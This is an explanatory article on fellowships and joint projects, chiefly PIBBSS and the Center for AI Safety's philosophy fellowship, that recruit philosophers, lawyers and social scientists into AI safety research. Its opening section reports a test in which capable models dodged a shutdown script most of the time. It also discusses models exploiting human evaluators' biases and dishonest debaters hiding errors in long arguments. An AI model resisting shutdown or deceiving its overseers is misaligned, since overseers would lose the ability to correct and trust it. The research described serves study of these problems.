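# Fellowships and joint projects that bring non-technical scholars into AI safety research

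## Why AI safety programmes recruit scholars from outside computer science

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Most AI safety researchers come from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since about 2022, charities, universities, public funders and AI companies have also paid philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and other academics to work on AI safety, usually for a fixed period.

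A non-technical scholar is a researcher trained in the humanities, law or the social sciences, without a background in machine learning or experience of building and testing AI models. The term can mislead, because philosophers who study rational choice prove theorems, and experimental psychologists often know more statistics than programmers do.

Safety research overlaps with responsible AI, which is research and practice on the social and ethical effects of AI in use, such as fairness, accountability and creative rights. If a company uses an AI system to screen job applicants, a responsible AI researcher would want to know whether the system marks women down and who rejected applicants can complain to. A safety researcher would worry more about a far more capable system with control of the company's accounts and computers, which might, for example, hide its mistakes or work around an order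 to stop. The line is blurry, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an early call for this kind of recruiting, treats the biases that present-day systems pick up from their training data as an existing alignment problem. But the two fields have largely separate funders and conferences, and some mutual suspicion, which affects who applies to which programmes. Some of the funding for humanities scholars, including from Britain's BRAID programme, is for responsible AI, so its results bear on safety only indirectly.

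The general argument for recruiting outsiders is that the field is small and young. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, made this argument in an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving estimated that alignment had so far received a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. With so few approaches tried, one good idea from another field could make a large difference. Irving's precedent was public-key cryptography, where a few core ideas made secure communication possible. This example supports seeking new ideas more than it supports recruiting outsiders, because the ideas came from people already working on codes and computing. The specialists Irving thought likely to help were complexity theorists, learning theorists,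 economists, physicists and cognitive scientists, most of them highly mathematical. That list gives little support for recruiting a legal historian, for example, so each discipline needs its own case, starting from a problem it could help solve.

### Shutdown, liability and human judgement

An AI system with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't finish the task once it is off. A system designed to prefer shutdown may instead try to cause it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore asked how to design an agent (an AI system that acts on its own to reach goals) that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that such an agent is hard to create under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, such as that if it prefers A to B and B to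 C, it prefers A to C. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), disputes how much follows from Thornley's argument. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it on request. The dog would rather eat it but still obeys, so an agent can prefer to carry on and still be willing to stop when asked. Thorstad also removes Thornley's ban on agents causing their own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably ought to encourage people to switch it off.

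This is conceptual research, which clarifies ideas and arguments, such as what a goal or deception is, without running experiments on models. Experiments on shutdown show why the concepts matter. Thorstad recounts a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models dodged the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next task, and the behaviour disappeared. Deciding whether the models in the original test resisted shutdown or misread an odd instruction requires a view of what counts as resistance, and rerunning the test will not provide one.

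Liability for harm caused by AI is a legal question. Suppose one company builds an AI agent, a second company rents it out, and the agent breaks into a stranger's computers while doing a job for a customer. Who should pay? The customer gave the order, the second company chose where to use the agent, and the builder knows most about how it behaves. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the victim has to show that one of them failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, which is difficult when even the builder cannot fully predict the system. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. It gives developers a reason to look for dangers they could have missed without being negligent, but it may also discourage small firms from making useful products. Neither rule does much about a disaster so large that the liable company would go bankrupt long before paying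 for the damage. Technical evidence can help show whether a standard test would have caught the fault, but it cannot settle who ought to bear the loss.

AI safety programmes recruit psychologists because companies train AI models partly on human judgements. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns to sound confident. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors when they check the work of models more capable than themselves. Unlike random errors, these don't tend to cancel out over many ratings, and a capable model could learn to exploit them. Psychologists can study how well people judge an AI system's arguments and whether anything can help them judge better.

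### Irving and Askell's proposal

Irving and Amanda Askell put that question to social scientists in February 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Their main example was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and are rewarded for persuading a human judge. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win, because an honest debater can point out the flaw in a false argument, and following the exchange is easier for the judge than working out the answer alone. In their toy example about where to go on holiday, one system proposes Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

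Irving and Askell suspected that debate would remove bias and error if judges were above a certain threshold of ability, and amplify both if they were below it. Nobody knew which side of that threshold ordinary people fall on. They wanted social scientists to find out how good untrained judges are, whether researchers can identify good judges or train the rest, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They also wanted to know which kinds of question and styles of debate people handle best, and whether groups judge better than individuals.

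The AI systems of 2019 could not hold a debate, so two people, one instructed to lie, would argue in their place before a human judge. Researchers would apply the lessons once AI systems could debate. Such an experiment needs no machine learning, only someone who knows how to run careful experiments on people. In a prototype, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. But in an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and believed the liar.

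Irving and Askell acknowledged that human debaters may be poor liars, in which case honest arguments would win in the laboratory but might still lose to those of a well-trained machine. Their title is broader than their proposal. They listed economics, political science and law among the useful fields, but the work they described was for people who design rigorous experiments on human reasoning, with little for an ethnographer or a contract lawyer to do.

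When OpenAI published *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), it advertised full-time posts for social scientists in the accompanying announcement, and several of its researchers helped to organise a workshop at Stanford. Later that year, a team at OpenAI ran the experiments. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over short, tricky physics puzzles. The target was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Dishonest debaters evaded their opponents by ignoring awkward questions, or by using a vague phrase early on and deciding later what it had meant. The team tightened the rules, but *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a worse problem that they did not know how to fix: a dishonest debater can often build an argument so long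 that its fatal error is very hard to find, even for an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false.

Irving and Askell had said in advance that a negative result would be valuable, and this one gave theorists a specific problem to work on. It is less clear how far the research was social science. Barnes and colleagues first planned to collect many judgements from online workers and compare them statistically, but they switched to quick trials, mostly among themselves.

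Other groups ran larger studies of judges. One hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judge could not read. Judges did significantly better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, though the speaker who presented the work in *Empirical Progress on Debate* cautioned that it covered only one domain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

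Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) give the most direct answer to the 2019 questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not raise it. A weighted vote among several judges produced a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy started low, however, and judges were still wrong about four times in ten after debate, which makes their judgments an unreliable basis for training.

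In those experiments AI models did the arguing, so ordinary debates no longer need human stand-ins. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, still proposes using human participants in more elaborate methods wherever models cannot yet carry out the procedure. It credits Irving and Askell with inspiring its list of open problems about human judgement. The institute's alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a scheme to draw experts from other fields into alignment. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the announcement of a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, gives the project's size as £30 million.

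### Skills, mentors and what experiments cannot settle

The main objection to recruiting non-technical scholars is that much useful safety work now consists of training models, probing them and interpreting the results, and someone who cannot do these things depends on someone who can. Mentors, the experienced researchers who supervise newcomers' projects, are scarce and have limited time. If they spend an hour explaining to a philosopher how training works, they cannot spend it with a young engineer who could run an experiment tomorrow. The history of research on debate gives the objection some support. When Barnes and Christiano hit their obstacle, they considered ways of trusting what a model has learned without checking each argument, and thought machine learning experiments or theory were a better route to that than further experiments on people.

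Defenders reply that experiments alone cannot settle some of the questions, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore test substitutes, such as a model's honesty under examination or the behaviour of a weaker model, and somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the original system. That judgement has no clear criteria for success, and people get it wrong in systematic ways. Work on human error has a similar problem, and a reader of Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asked how anyone could measure people's error rate on questions whose true answers nobody knows.

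Bowkis and colleagues also sketch an early stage of automated research in which AI agents do much of the experimental work and people still make most of the hard judgements. If research develops this way, hands-on skill should become less scarce, which should weaken the objection.

Still, the reply establishes only that some of the work can't be done by experiment, not that a philosopher or a lawyer would do it better than a thoughtful engineer. If human judgement is unreliable on such tasks, it isn't clear that a doctorate in philosophy would help. Whether the programmes are worth the mentors' time depends partly on retention, meaning whether participants still do AI safety research after the programme ends. It also depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. If a philosopher would have moved into the field anyway,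 that move doesn't count as an effect of the fellowship.

### Forms of programme

Organisers have tried six basic arrangements. Much of the difference between them lies in who supplies the technical knowledge that the scholar lacks.

In a mentored fellowship, the organisers pay a scholar to do research for a fixed period and pair them with a mentor. One example is PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that began in 2022, whose founders hoped to learn from existing research on intelligent behaviour in brains, evolution and societies. Fellows get close attention and a project that somebody in the field wants done. However, mentors are the scarcest resource, and each extra fellow needs another mentor or a share of an existing one's time.

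A single-discipline cohort is a group of fellows from one field. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, assembled one from philosophers in 2023 because it considered AI safety's concepts imprecise and philosophers well suited to clarifying them. Fellows in such a cohort can all attend the same lectures and criticise each other's drafts in a shared vocabulary, but they can also end up writing mainly for each other.

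PIBBSS and CAIS built dedicated programmes for scholars from outside technical AI research. GovAI (a research organisation that studies AI governance), ERA and the Future Impact Group run general-intake programmes, where non-technical scholars join a cohort of people from many backgrounds. A lawyer in a general-intake programme may work beside an engineer and learn a good deal from their conversations, but may also have to compete with engineers for a place. Anyone assessing how well such a programme serves non-technical scholars must first identify them among the participants.

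A placement is a fellowship in which the scholar works with a host organisation, such as a company or a broadcaster. BRAID has used placements for humanities researchers. The host provides technical knowledge, a current problem to work on and a chance to see how its staff make decisions. But the host also has its own interests, and a scholar who depends on its goodwill for access may hesitate to publish unflattering findings.

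A joint grant pays for a project that a technical researcher and a scholar from another field lead as equals. The scholar can shape an experiment before anyone runs it. Joint grants suit academics who already have posts and contacts better than newcomers, who have to find a willing partner before applying.

In a company fellowship, such as Anthropic's, an AI developer chooses the fellows, pays them and supervises their work. Fellows learn from people who build the models, and the company can hire the ones it likes. But the company that pays them also sells the technology whose dangers they study, so their independence is harder to secure than it would be at a university.

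## The PIBBSS fellowship: scholars from many fields paired with AI safety mentors

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pays researchers from other fields to spend about three months on a project with an AI safety mentor. Nora Ammann, whose background includes political theory and philosophy of science, founded it in 2021 with a colleague who goes by TJ. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

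Brains, ant colonies and markets all do things that look intelligent, and scientists studied them long before anyone built an AI system. The founders were betting that some of this knowledge would apply to AI systems more capable than any that exist today. In its retrospective on the first cohort, PIBBSS acknowledged that natural and artificial systems differ in ways that researchers have to watch for, and said it was sceptical of interdisciplinary work "for the sake of it".

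This aim makes PIBBSS an imperfect test of what non-technical scholars can do for AI safety. A physicist or a computational neuroscientist may never have thought about AI risk, but can usually program and follow the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The fellowship has taken many such people, so even if a cohort does well overall, we may learn little about the philosophers and economists in it.

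### From application to symposium

Dušan Nešić, the operations director, described the 2024 selection process in a reply to *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a post by the donor Ryan Kidd. Applicants sent a CV and a letter of motivation to a group of board members, alumni, past mentors and others who knew the programme well. Applicants the group liked went on to a work trial, where they wrote a research proposal and did an exercise in "research consolidation", a phrase Nešić did not explain. Then came interviews and the search for a mentor.

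Lucas Teixeira, then the research director, said in the same exchange that mentors made the final decisions, which gives their own interests a lot of weight. A mentor who works on the mathematics of decision-making can easily see a use for a logician but may not know how a historian could contribute. Applicants don't need to bring a project. In the call for its Cape Town cohort, PIBBSS offered to help them find a mentor and develop a proposal during the interviews.

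New fellows start with a reading group. In 2022 it ran for six weeks and introduced them to AI risk before the fellowship proper. They then went to a retreat outside Oxford, where sessions covered instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things, such as money or not being switched off) and how comparisons between natural and artificial systems fail. Fellows also heard introductory lectures on information theory and on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. At a second retreat, near Prague, they practised working out exactly where they disagreed. One practice question was whether a cell represents its surroundings in a fundamentally different way from a person.

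The 2023 cohort worked remotely for the first half of the summer and together in Prague for the second. In *Retrospective*, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić reported that most of that year's mentors had one fellow and some had two. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers allowed this only if they liked the research idea and had good evidence that the person could work alone, and they thought it went well. If they were right, a programme can grow somewhat without finding more mentors, though most scholars probably couldn't work alone after six weeks of reading.

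Each fellow in 2023 also wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end. These set out the project's goal and plan, and how the work was supposed to reduce the risks from AI. They included a pre-mortem, in which the writer imagines that the project has failed and works out why. The summer ended with a symposium, where fellows presented their work to about 170 people.

Matthew Lutz's project from that year shows what the founders had in mind. Lutz had studied army ants, which hunt in large groups and together do things no single ant could. During the fellowship, Lutz tested whether groups of language models had abilities that a single, more powerful model lacked. Ninell Oldenburg studied how an AI agent could learn a community's unwritten rules, a problem closer to social science. Oldenburg built a simulation in which agents assumed that the others shared a set of rules and inferred those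 rules by watching who complied and who didn't. The agents could then settle on a stable set of rules despite starting with different beliefs.

### Who took part

The organisers published a count of the first cohort's fellows by field. Eight came from the humanities and social sciences: about five philosophers, two economists and one computational social scientist. The other twelve came from physics and the study of complex systems (about four), neuroscience and computational cognitive science (four), biology (three) and chemistry (one). The philosophers specialised in formal philosophy or the philosophy of science. There were no lawyers, historians or political theorists.

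| Cohort | Fellows and mentors | Place | Terms and design | Fellows' fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 20 fellows, 14 mentors | Retreats near Oxford and Prague; optional shared office in Prague | $3,000 a month for 12 weeks | About 8 from the humanities and social sciences, about 12 from the natural sciences |
| Summer 2023 | 18 fellows, 11 mentors | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | Three reports and a symposium | Includes a law professor and an ant researcher; no full breakdown |
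| Summer 2024 | 12 fellows, at least 9 mentors | London | Three-month residency; no closing retreat | Includes a mathematician, a biomedical researcher and a journalist; no full breakdown |
| Summer 2025 | Not given in the call | Not given in the call | Three months, with an added track on cooperation in AI systems | Not given in the call |
| Summer 2026 | Not given in the call | London | $4,000 a month plus housing support | Not given in the call |
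| November 2026 to February 2027 | About 20 fellows planned | Cape Town | $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight | Not given in the call |

The organisers described every fellow's work in 2023 and 2024 but not every fellow's discipline, so a rough sorting of the projects has to replace a count by discipline. In 2023 about nine of the 18 projects were mainly conceptual, legal or strategic, including an analysis of what it would mean for a user to trust an AI system and an overview of how people might misuse very powerful AI. The other nine were mathematical or experimental. In 2024, going by PIBBSS's descriptions, only two of the 12 projects were mainly conceptual, one on how to look for consciousness in language models and one on the core concepts behind goal-directed thought. Nine were mathematical or experimental. The remaining fellow, Shaun Raviv, spent the summer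 learning about AI safety so he could write journalism about it.

The large drop from half the projects to a sixth suggests that by its third year the fellowship had fewer places for people who work mainly with arguments. Projects are a poor guide to fellows' degrees, though, since a philosopher can run experiments.

The later cohorts are harder to assess because the calls for applications give the terms but don't name the fellows. In its call for 2025, PIBBSS said it had supported around 50 researchers, which matches the total for the first three cohorts. The Cape Town call, issued in mid-2026, gives the number of alumni as over 73. If the organisers counted only fellows, the 2025 cohort probably had about twenty people.

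### Results and admitted failures

In 2022 the organisers judged that "at least 6–10" of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on a promising line of research. They also believed that 11 to 15 fellows had learned a significant amount about AI risk, and that the programme had made a significant difference to 12. Some of those 12 had changed research direction or taken new jobs.

All of these figures are assessments by the organisers themselves, who did not say what counted as "interesting" progress or a "significant" effect. Their main reason for the figure of 12 was that many fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk before they arrived. This shows that the fellowship reached them early, but not that they would have stayed away from the subject without it. ChatGPT came out less than three months after the cohort finished, and researchers who study minds might well have become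 interested in AI by the following summer.

The survey of mentors deals more directly with the objection that such programmes waste scarce experts' time. Ten of the 14 mentors replied. Eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those said it had been better. Those eight would still be a majority of the 14 even if all four who didn't reply were disappointed. Mentors said they had gained new perspectives on their own research, possible collaborators and some finished work. They had all volunteered, so they probably liked the idea to begin with.

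For 2023, Ammann and Nešić published comments from the surveys instead of figures. One mentor had received pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week in return for very little guidance. Another valued having two clever people to talk to, because almost nobody at the mentor's own university worked on alignment. The organisers thought the programme had led more fellows into AI risk research than in 2022, but gave no number to compare with that year's 12. They also noted that the average fellow had about three years' more research experience than in the first cohort, so better results may be due as much to the choice of fellows as to the residency and the reports.

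The 2024 survey was small. Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at least seven out of ten, and eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. Most rated the mentoring as more useful than their usual work. Some of the praise the organisers quoted was surprisingly modest. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from the activity inside it).

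PIBBSS openly acknowledged problems with the 2022 fellowship. The biggest was that fellows finished little that others could read. When a reader of the retrospective asked why it had no links to the research, the organisers replied that some fellows had submitted papers to journals or conferences, others wanted to develop their projects further first, and some had worked mainly to inform their mentor's research. When asked a similar question about the next year's call, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, the organisers said most of the first fellows were still working on publishable results.

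Some of the missing output appeared late. A 2022 fellowship project on how learners might motivate themselves over a lifetime became a paper at a cognitive science conference in 2024. The organisers suspected that academic incentives had contributed to the delay. Fellows with university careers preferred papers to the quick forum posts that much of the AI safety field reads, and some had other commitments that took up time. PIBBSS therefore planned to take more care over applicants with conflicting obligations. That could work against the programme's purpose, because established professors nearly always have them.

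The second failure was in teaching. Fellows who worked on aligning systems built with current machine learning methods struggled more than the rest, and the organisers concluded that they had not taught these fellows enough about those methods. Most of the successful projects in this group belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. Projects on the theory of agents, complex systems and the nature of minds did better, although only about half of these gained momentum.

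The organisers explained this gap by saying that philosophers and scientists already share a vocabulary with people who work on the theory of agents. Both groups argue about decision theory and about what counts as a goal. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network trains has no such shared vocabulary, and first has to work out what, if anything, corresponds to a gene or a generation. The organisers acknowledged, however, that the easier, theoretical research would reduce the risks from AI mostly indirectly, by helping people predict how AI systems will behave and specify what they want from them.

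These results partly support the objection that newcomers without technical skills depend on those who have them. The dependence was worst on projects about current systems, and the programme never eliminated it. By 2024 most fellows were doing mathematical or experimental work, but the organisers still wanted to provide more technical support for experiments. They also wanted to improve the cohesion of the cohort, which had lost its closing retreat to budget cuts, and the support fellows received after the programme ended.

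PIBBSS also attracted few people from what it called the theoretical or conceptual social sciences, such as legal theory, political theory and institutional economics, and described this as a missed opportunity. A year later, Ammann and Nešić wrote that they still believed there were valuable lessons to learn from social systems, but had made more progress with neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and people who study dynamical systems. The 2023 cohort did include one law professor, who probably became the programme's best-known fellow from outside the sciences.

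### Gabriel Weil's move from climate law to AI liability

Gabriel Weil teaches at Touro University's law school in New York. Weil previously worked in climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Gabriel Weil*. In Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, Weil recalled that the fellowship let Weil learn the technical side of AI risk quickly. Weil then noticed that people without legal training were discussing whether liability could make AI safer, but that "the discourse was totally failing to engage with existing tort law doctrine". Tort law lets people sue for harm done to them. Once Weil understood the risks, explaining how courts would treat them was fairly easy.

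The paper from the fellowship is about how to make AI companies bear the cost of the risks they create. In a *Post series on "Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI"*, which Ammann shared on a forum for AI safety researchers, Weil identified two gaps in current law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages (money beyond compensation, normally meant to punish) only in limited circumstances.

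Weil proposed closing the first gap with strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and Weil argued that developing some advanced AI systems belongs in that category.

Weil proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to collect money in advance for catastrophes that no company or insurer could pay for, or that would leave no court in which to sue. Suppose a company releases a system that has a one in a million chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and a one in a thousand chance of a minor accident arising from the same fault. The expected cost of the catastrophe is a million dollars, which the company would never pay. If courts charged a billion dollars in punitive damages for the minor accident, the company's expected payment would also be a million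 dollars, and it would have a reason to spend up to that much on removing the danger. In general, the punitive damages equal the expected cost of the catastrophe divided by the chance of the smaller accident.

Companies could still avoid paying damages if they had too little money. Weil therefore also wants developers to carry liability insurance, and the required amount would rise as their models gain potentially dangerous abilities. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a notice for a talk at Harvard, lists insurance, strict liability and punitive damages as the three parts of the framework.

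The scheme depends on minor accidents happening. If a dangerous system causes no harm until the day it does something irreparable, there is no earlier case in which to award damages. The scheme also depends on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that. If the chance in the example were one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the punitive damages would be a hundred billion dollars. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) raised both problems and asked whether such big changes to liability law are feasible. Weil has also written about how technical safety researchers could help courts apply punitive damages, a question those researchers had not been asking.

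Weil's example is good evidence that a legal scholar can contribute something the field lacked. It is weaker evidence for the founders' original idea that studying natural or social systems can show how AI might behave, because Weil applied ordinary legal expertise to a legal problem that AI safety researchers had noticed. The fellowship gave Weil a quick education, time and contacts, which a programme with no theory about intelligent behaviour could also provide.

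The programme and its admirers also rely heavily on this one case. Ammann and Nešić put it first in their highlights of 2023, Kidd gave it as one of three reasons to admire the programme's record, and PIBBSS listed it twice in an appeal for money, as a research result and as a career change. Principles of Intelligence quotes Weil on its home page as saying that it "gave me my start in AI safety". Weil is well placed to know and is probably right, but has also joined the organisation's board. The same page quotes the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow and now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, who credits the programme with showing how to connect academic philosophy with AI safety research. Weil and Herrmann both stayed in academia, so a count of only moves to AI safety organisations would miss them.

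### The affiliate programme and the argument over Ryan Kidd's grant

In January 2024 PIBBSS began to support a few established researchers for longer periods, as affiliates. According to its home page, affiliates stay for six to 12 months and are paid $6,000 to $10,000 a month, compared with the $3,000 or $4,000 it has offered fellows. PIBBSS had six affiliates when it wrote its fundraising appeal. It chose them largely on their research record and sometimes on personal recommendation.

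The programme's most prominent example is Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had worked at Stanford. Shai and colleagues used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must keep track of to predict what comes next. The theory predicts a particular geometric pattern in a language model's internal activity, and they found it. Shai then founded a research organisation, Simplex, to pursue the idea. Another affiliate, Fernando Rosas, had published more than 125 papers on complex systems and related subjects.

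PIBBSS paired affiliates like these with experienced machine learning engineers, and said that this greatly improved Shai's experiments. It was a sensible response to the teaching problem of 2022, since hiring a competent programmer takes less time than turning a senior theorist into one. Philosophers and lawyers could presumably benefit from the same arrangement, but the affiliates PIBBSS described in its appeal were scientists.

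Kidd helps to run MATS, a ten-week training programme for AI safety researchers. In September 2024 Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, a website where selected people award grants, and explained why in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. About half of the research at MATS was applied, whereas PIBBSS mainly supported what Kidd called "blue sky" research, some of it unlikely to succeed but possibly crucial if the more conventional approaches to alignment failed. One of Kidd's favourite examples was Martín Soto's 2023 project in decision theory, a kind of work that companies have little reason to fund. Soto looked for an algorithm that would let an agent stick to the policy it would have chosen before learning certain facts, even mathematical ones, and found one with many but not all of the desired properties.

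Kidd also thought the field needed more "Connectors", people who link speculative theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Training one would ideally take 12 to 24 months, which MATS could not offer. The PIBBSS fellowship is also too short, at three months, so this part of the argument supports the affiliate programme rather than the fellowship.

Kidd worried that PIBBSS might be leaving speculative research for mainstream interpretability, which was easier to fund. Kidd thought this would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas" and PIBBSS was the most reputable one. Kidd admitted not having examined how PIBBSS selected its applicants, and urged it to publish its methods and ask for criticism. Clem von Stengel, who had led that summer's fellowship, agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS did not do it very well.

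Ammann, who had stepped down as leader that June but remained on the board, agreed with much of this and defended the change of direction. After two years she had not been entirely happy with the programme's concrete research output. She had seen many theories that seemed compelling but led nowhere, because nothing forced researchers to turn their abstract ideas into predictions about real systems. She wanted ambitious theory that researchers could test and revise as they went. To encourage this, she favoured devoting roughly 10 to 15% of each cohort to experimental machine learning. Above 20%, she would start to worry that the programme was losing its character.

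Teixeira replied that speculative research remained the central focus. Everyone has to study stand-ins for the highly capable systems that worry safety researchers, and today's language models are one kind among several. Teixeira preferred research that made early contact with those models, but did not think the fellowship should be limited to one director's taste. Adam Scholl, another commenter, was unconvinced, doubting that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have said their work depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asking whether PIBBSS would admit such people now. Teixeira said it would, and added that it would be surprising if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the practical engineering around them.

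A recent mentor who worked on interpretability argued for a slightly larger experimental share, between 10 and 20%, half of it interpretability. The mentor said that theorists and experimenters learned from each other at the retreats, and that PIBBSS might accept people with unusual backgrounds whom a more selective programme would turn down.

The 2024 cohort suggests that Kidd had a point. Six of its 12 projects were about language models, compared with about five of 18 the year before. Not all six were the mainstream work that Kidd feared. Aron Vallinder's project used language models to study how cooperation evolves in a culture. But the organisers reported more engagement with current machine learning and promised a better balance of research directions.

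The argument was mostly about which kinds of science to support, and it left the position of legal and political scholars unclear. By Ammann's standard, a theory should eventually let people intervene in the world and get the result they intended. A theory about neural networks can meet that standard in an afternoon's experiment, but Weil's could meet it only if a legislature or court adopted the scheme and companies then behaved more carefully. Finding out whether that happened would take years.

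Since then the organisation has grown most visibly in mathematics. It has advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto on the mathematical foundations of interpretability, and a six-week residency in London for researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields. The Cape Town call, however, invites applications from political theory, linguistics, media studies and "the humanities more broadly", a wider range than in the 2025 call. The organisers had also wanted legal and political theorists in 2022, but ended up with none.

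## The Center for AI Safety's fellowships: philosophers in 2023, other academics in 2026

Unlike PIBBSS, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recruited only philosophers for its 2023 fellowship, which makes the philosophers' contribution easier to assess. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered PhD students and postdocs $60,000, payment of their student fees and a housing stipend to work full-time on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. Fellows could continue earlier research during working hours if it suited the programme, but had to do any other work on evenings and weekends.

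The news list on the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page names ten philosophers, probably close to the whole cohort. Some were more senior than the fellows described in the announcement. Elliott Thornley and William D'Alessandro were postdocs, at Oxford and in Munich respectively, but Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers and Simon Goldstein was an associate professor at the Australian Catholic University.

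Nine of CAIS's thirteen guest speakers were philosophers or ethicists, including Shelly Kagan of Yale and Lara Buchak of Princeton. The other four were the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and David Krueger of Cambridge. CAIS advertised lectures and time with other philosophers, whereas PIBBSS had promised most of its fellows a mentor.

Most of the money probably came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, which recommended a $1,433,000 grant to CAIS. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023, a month after the fellowship began. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Neither funder gives a breakdown,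 but ten stipends of $60,000 would have used less than half of the grant. Dividing the whole grant by the number of papers would therefore overstate what each paper cost.

### The route from philosophy to engineering

CAIS intended each fellow to find a concept that AI safety researchers use unclearly, analyse it with the help of existing philosophy, and publish the result. Researchers and decision-makers could then reconsider which dangers are most serious and what to do about them. One example CAIS gave of a question that needed such analysis was whether and how advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

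The last step is the doubtful one, because few engineers read philosophy journals and the journals are slow. D'Alessandro posted a draft in May 2023, and *Philosophical Studies* accepted the finished paper a year later. CAIS partly avoided this problem by having fellows post drafts halfway through the programme. The collection, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss work in progress, with the stated aim of attracting feedback. Six of the fellows' drafts were public by mid-June. CAIS therefore had readable work from its fellows within six months, which PIBBSS had largely failed to get from its first cohort, and the fellows could still submit their work to journals.

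### What the fellows published

CAIS counted eighteen original papers in 2023, all "soon to be published". By 2026 it counted more than 25, with a book to come from Oxford University Press. It has not published a full list for either count, but readers can trace ten papers to journals through its news page and the references in Thorstad's critique of the shutdown problem.

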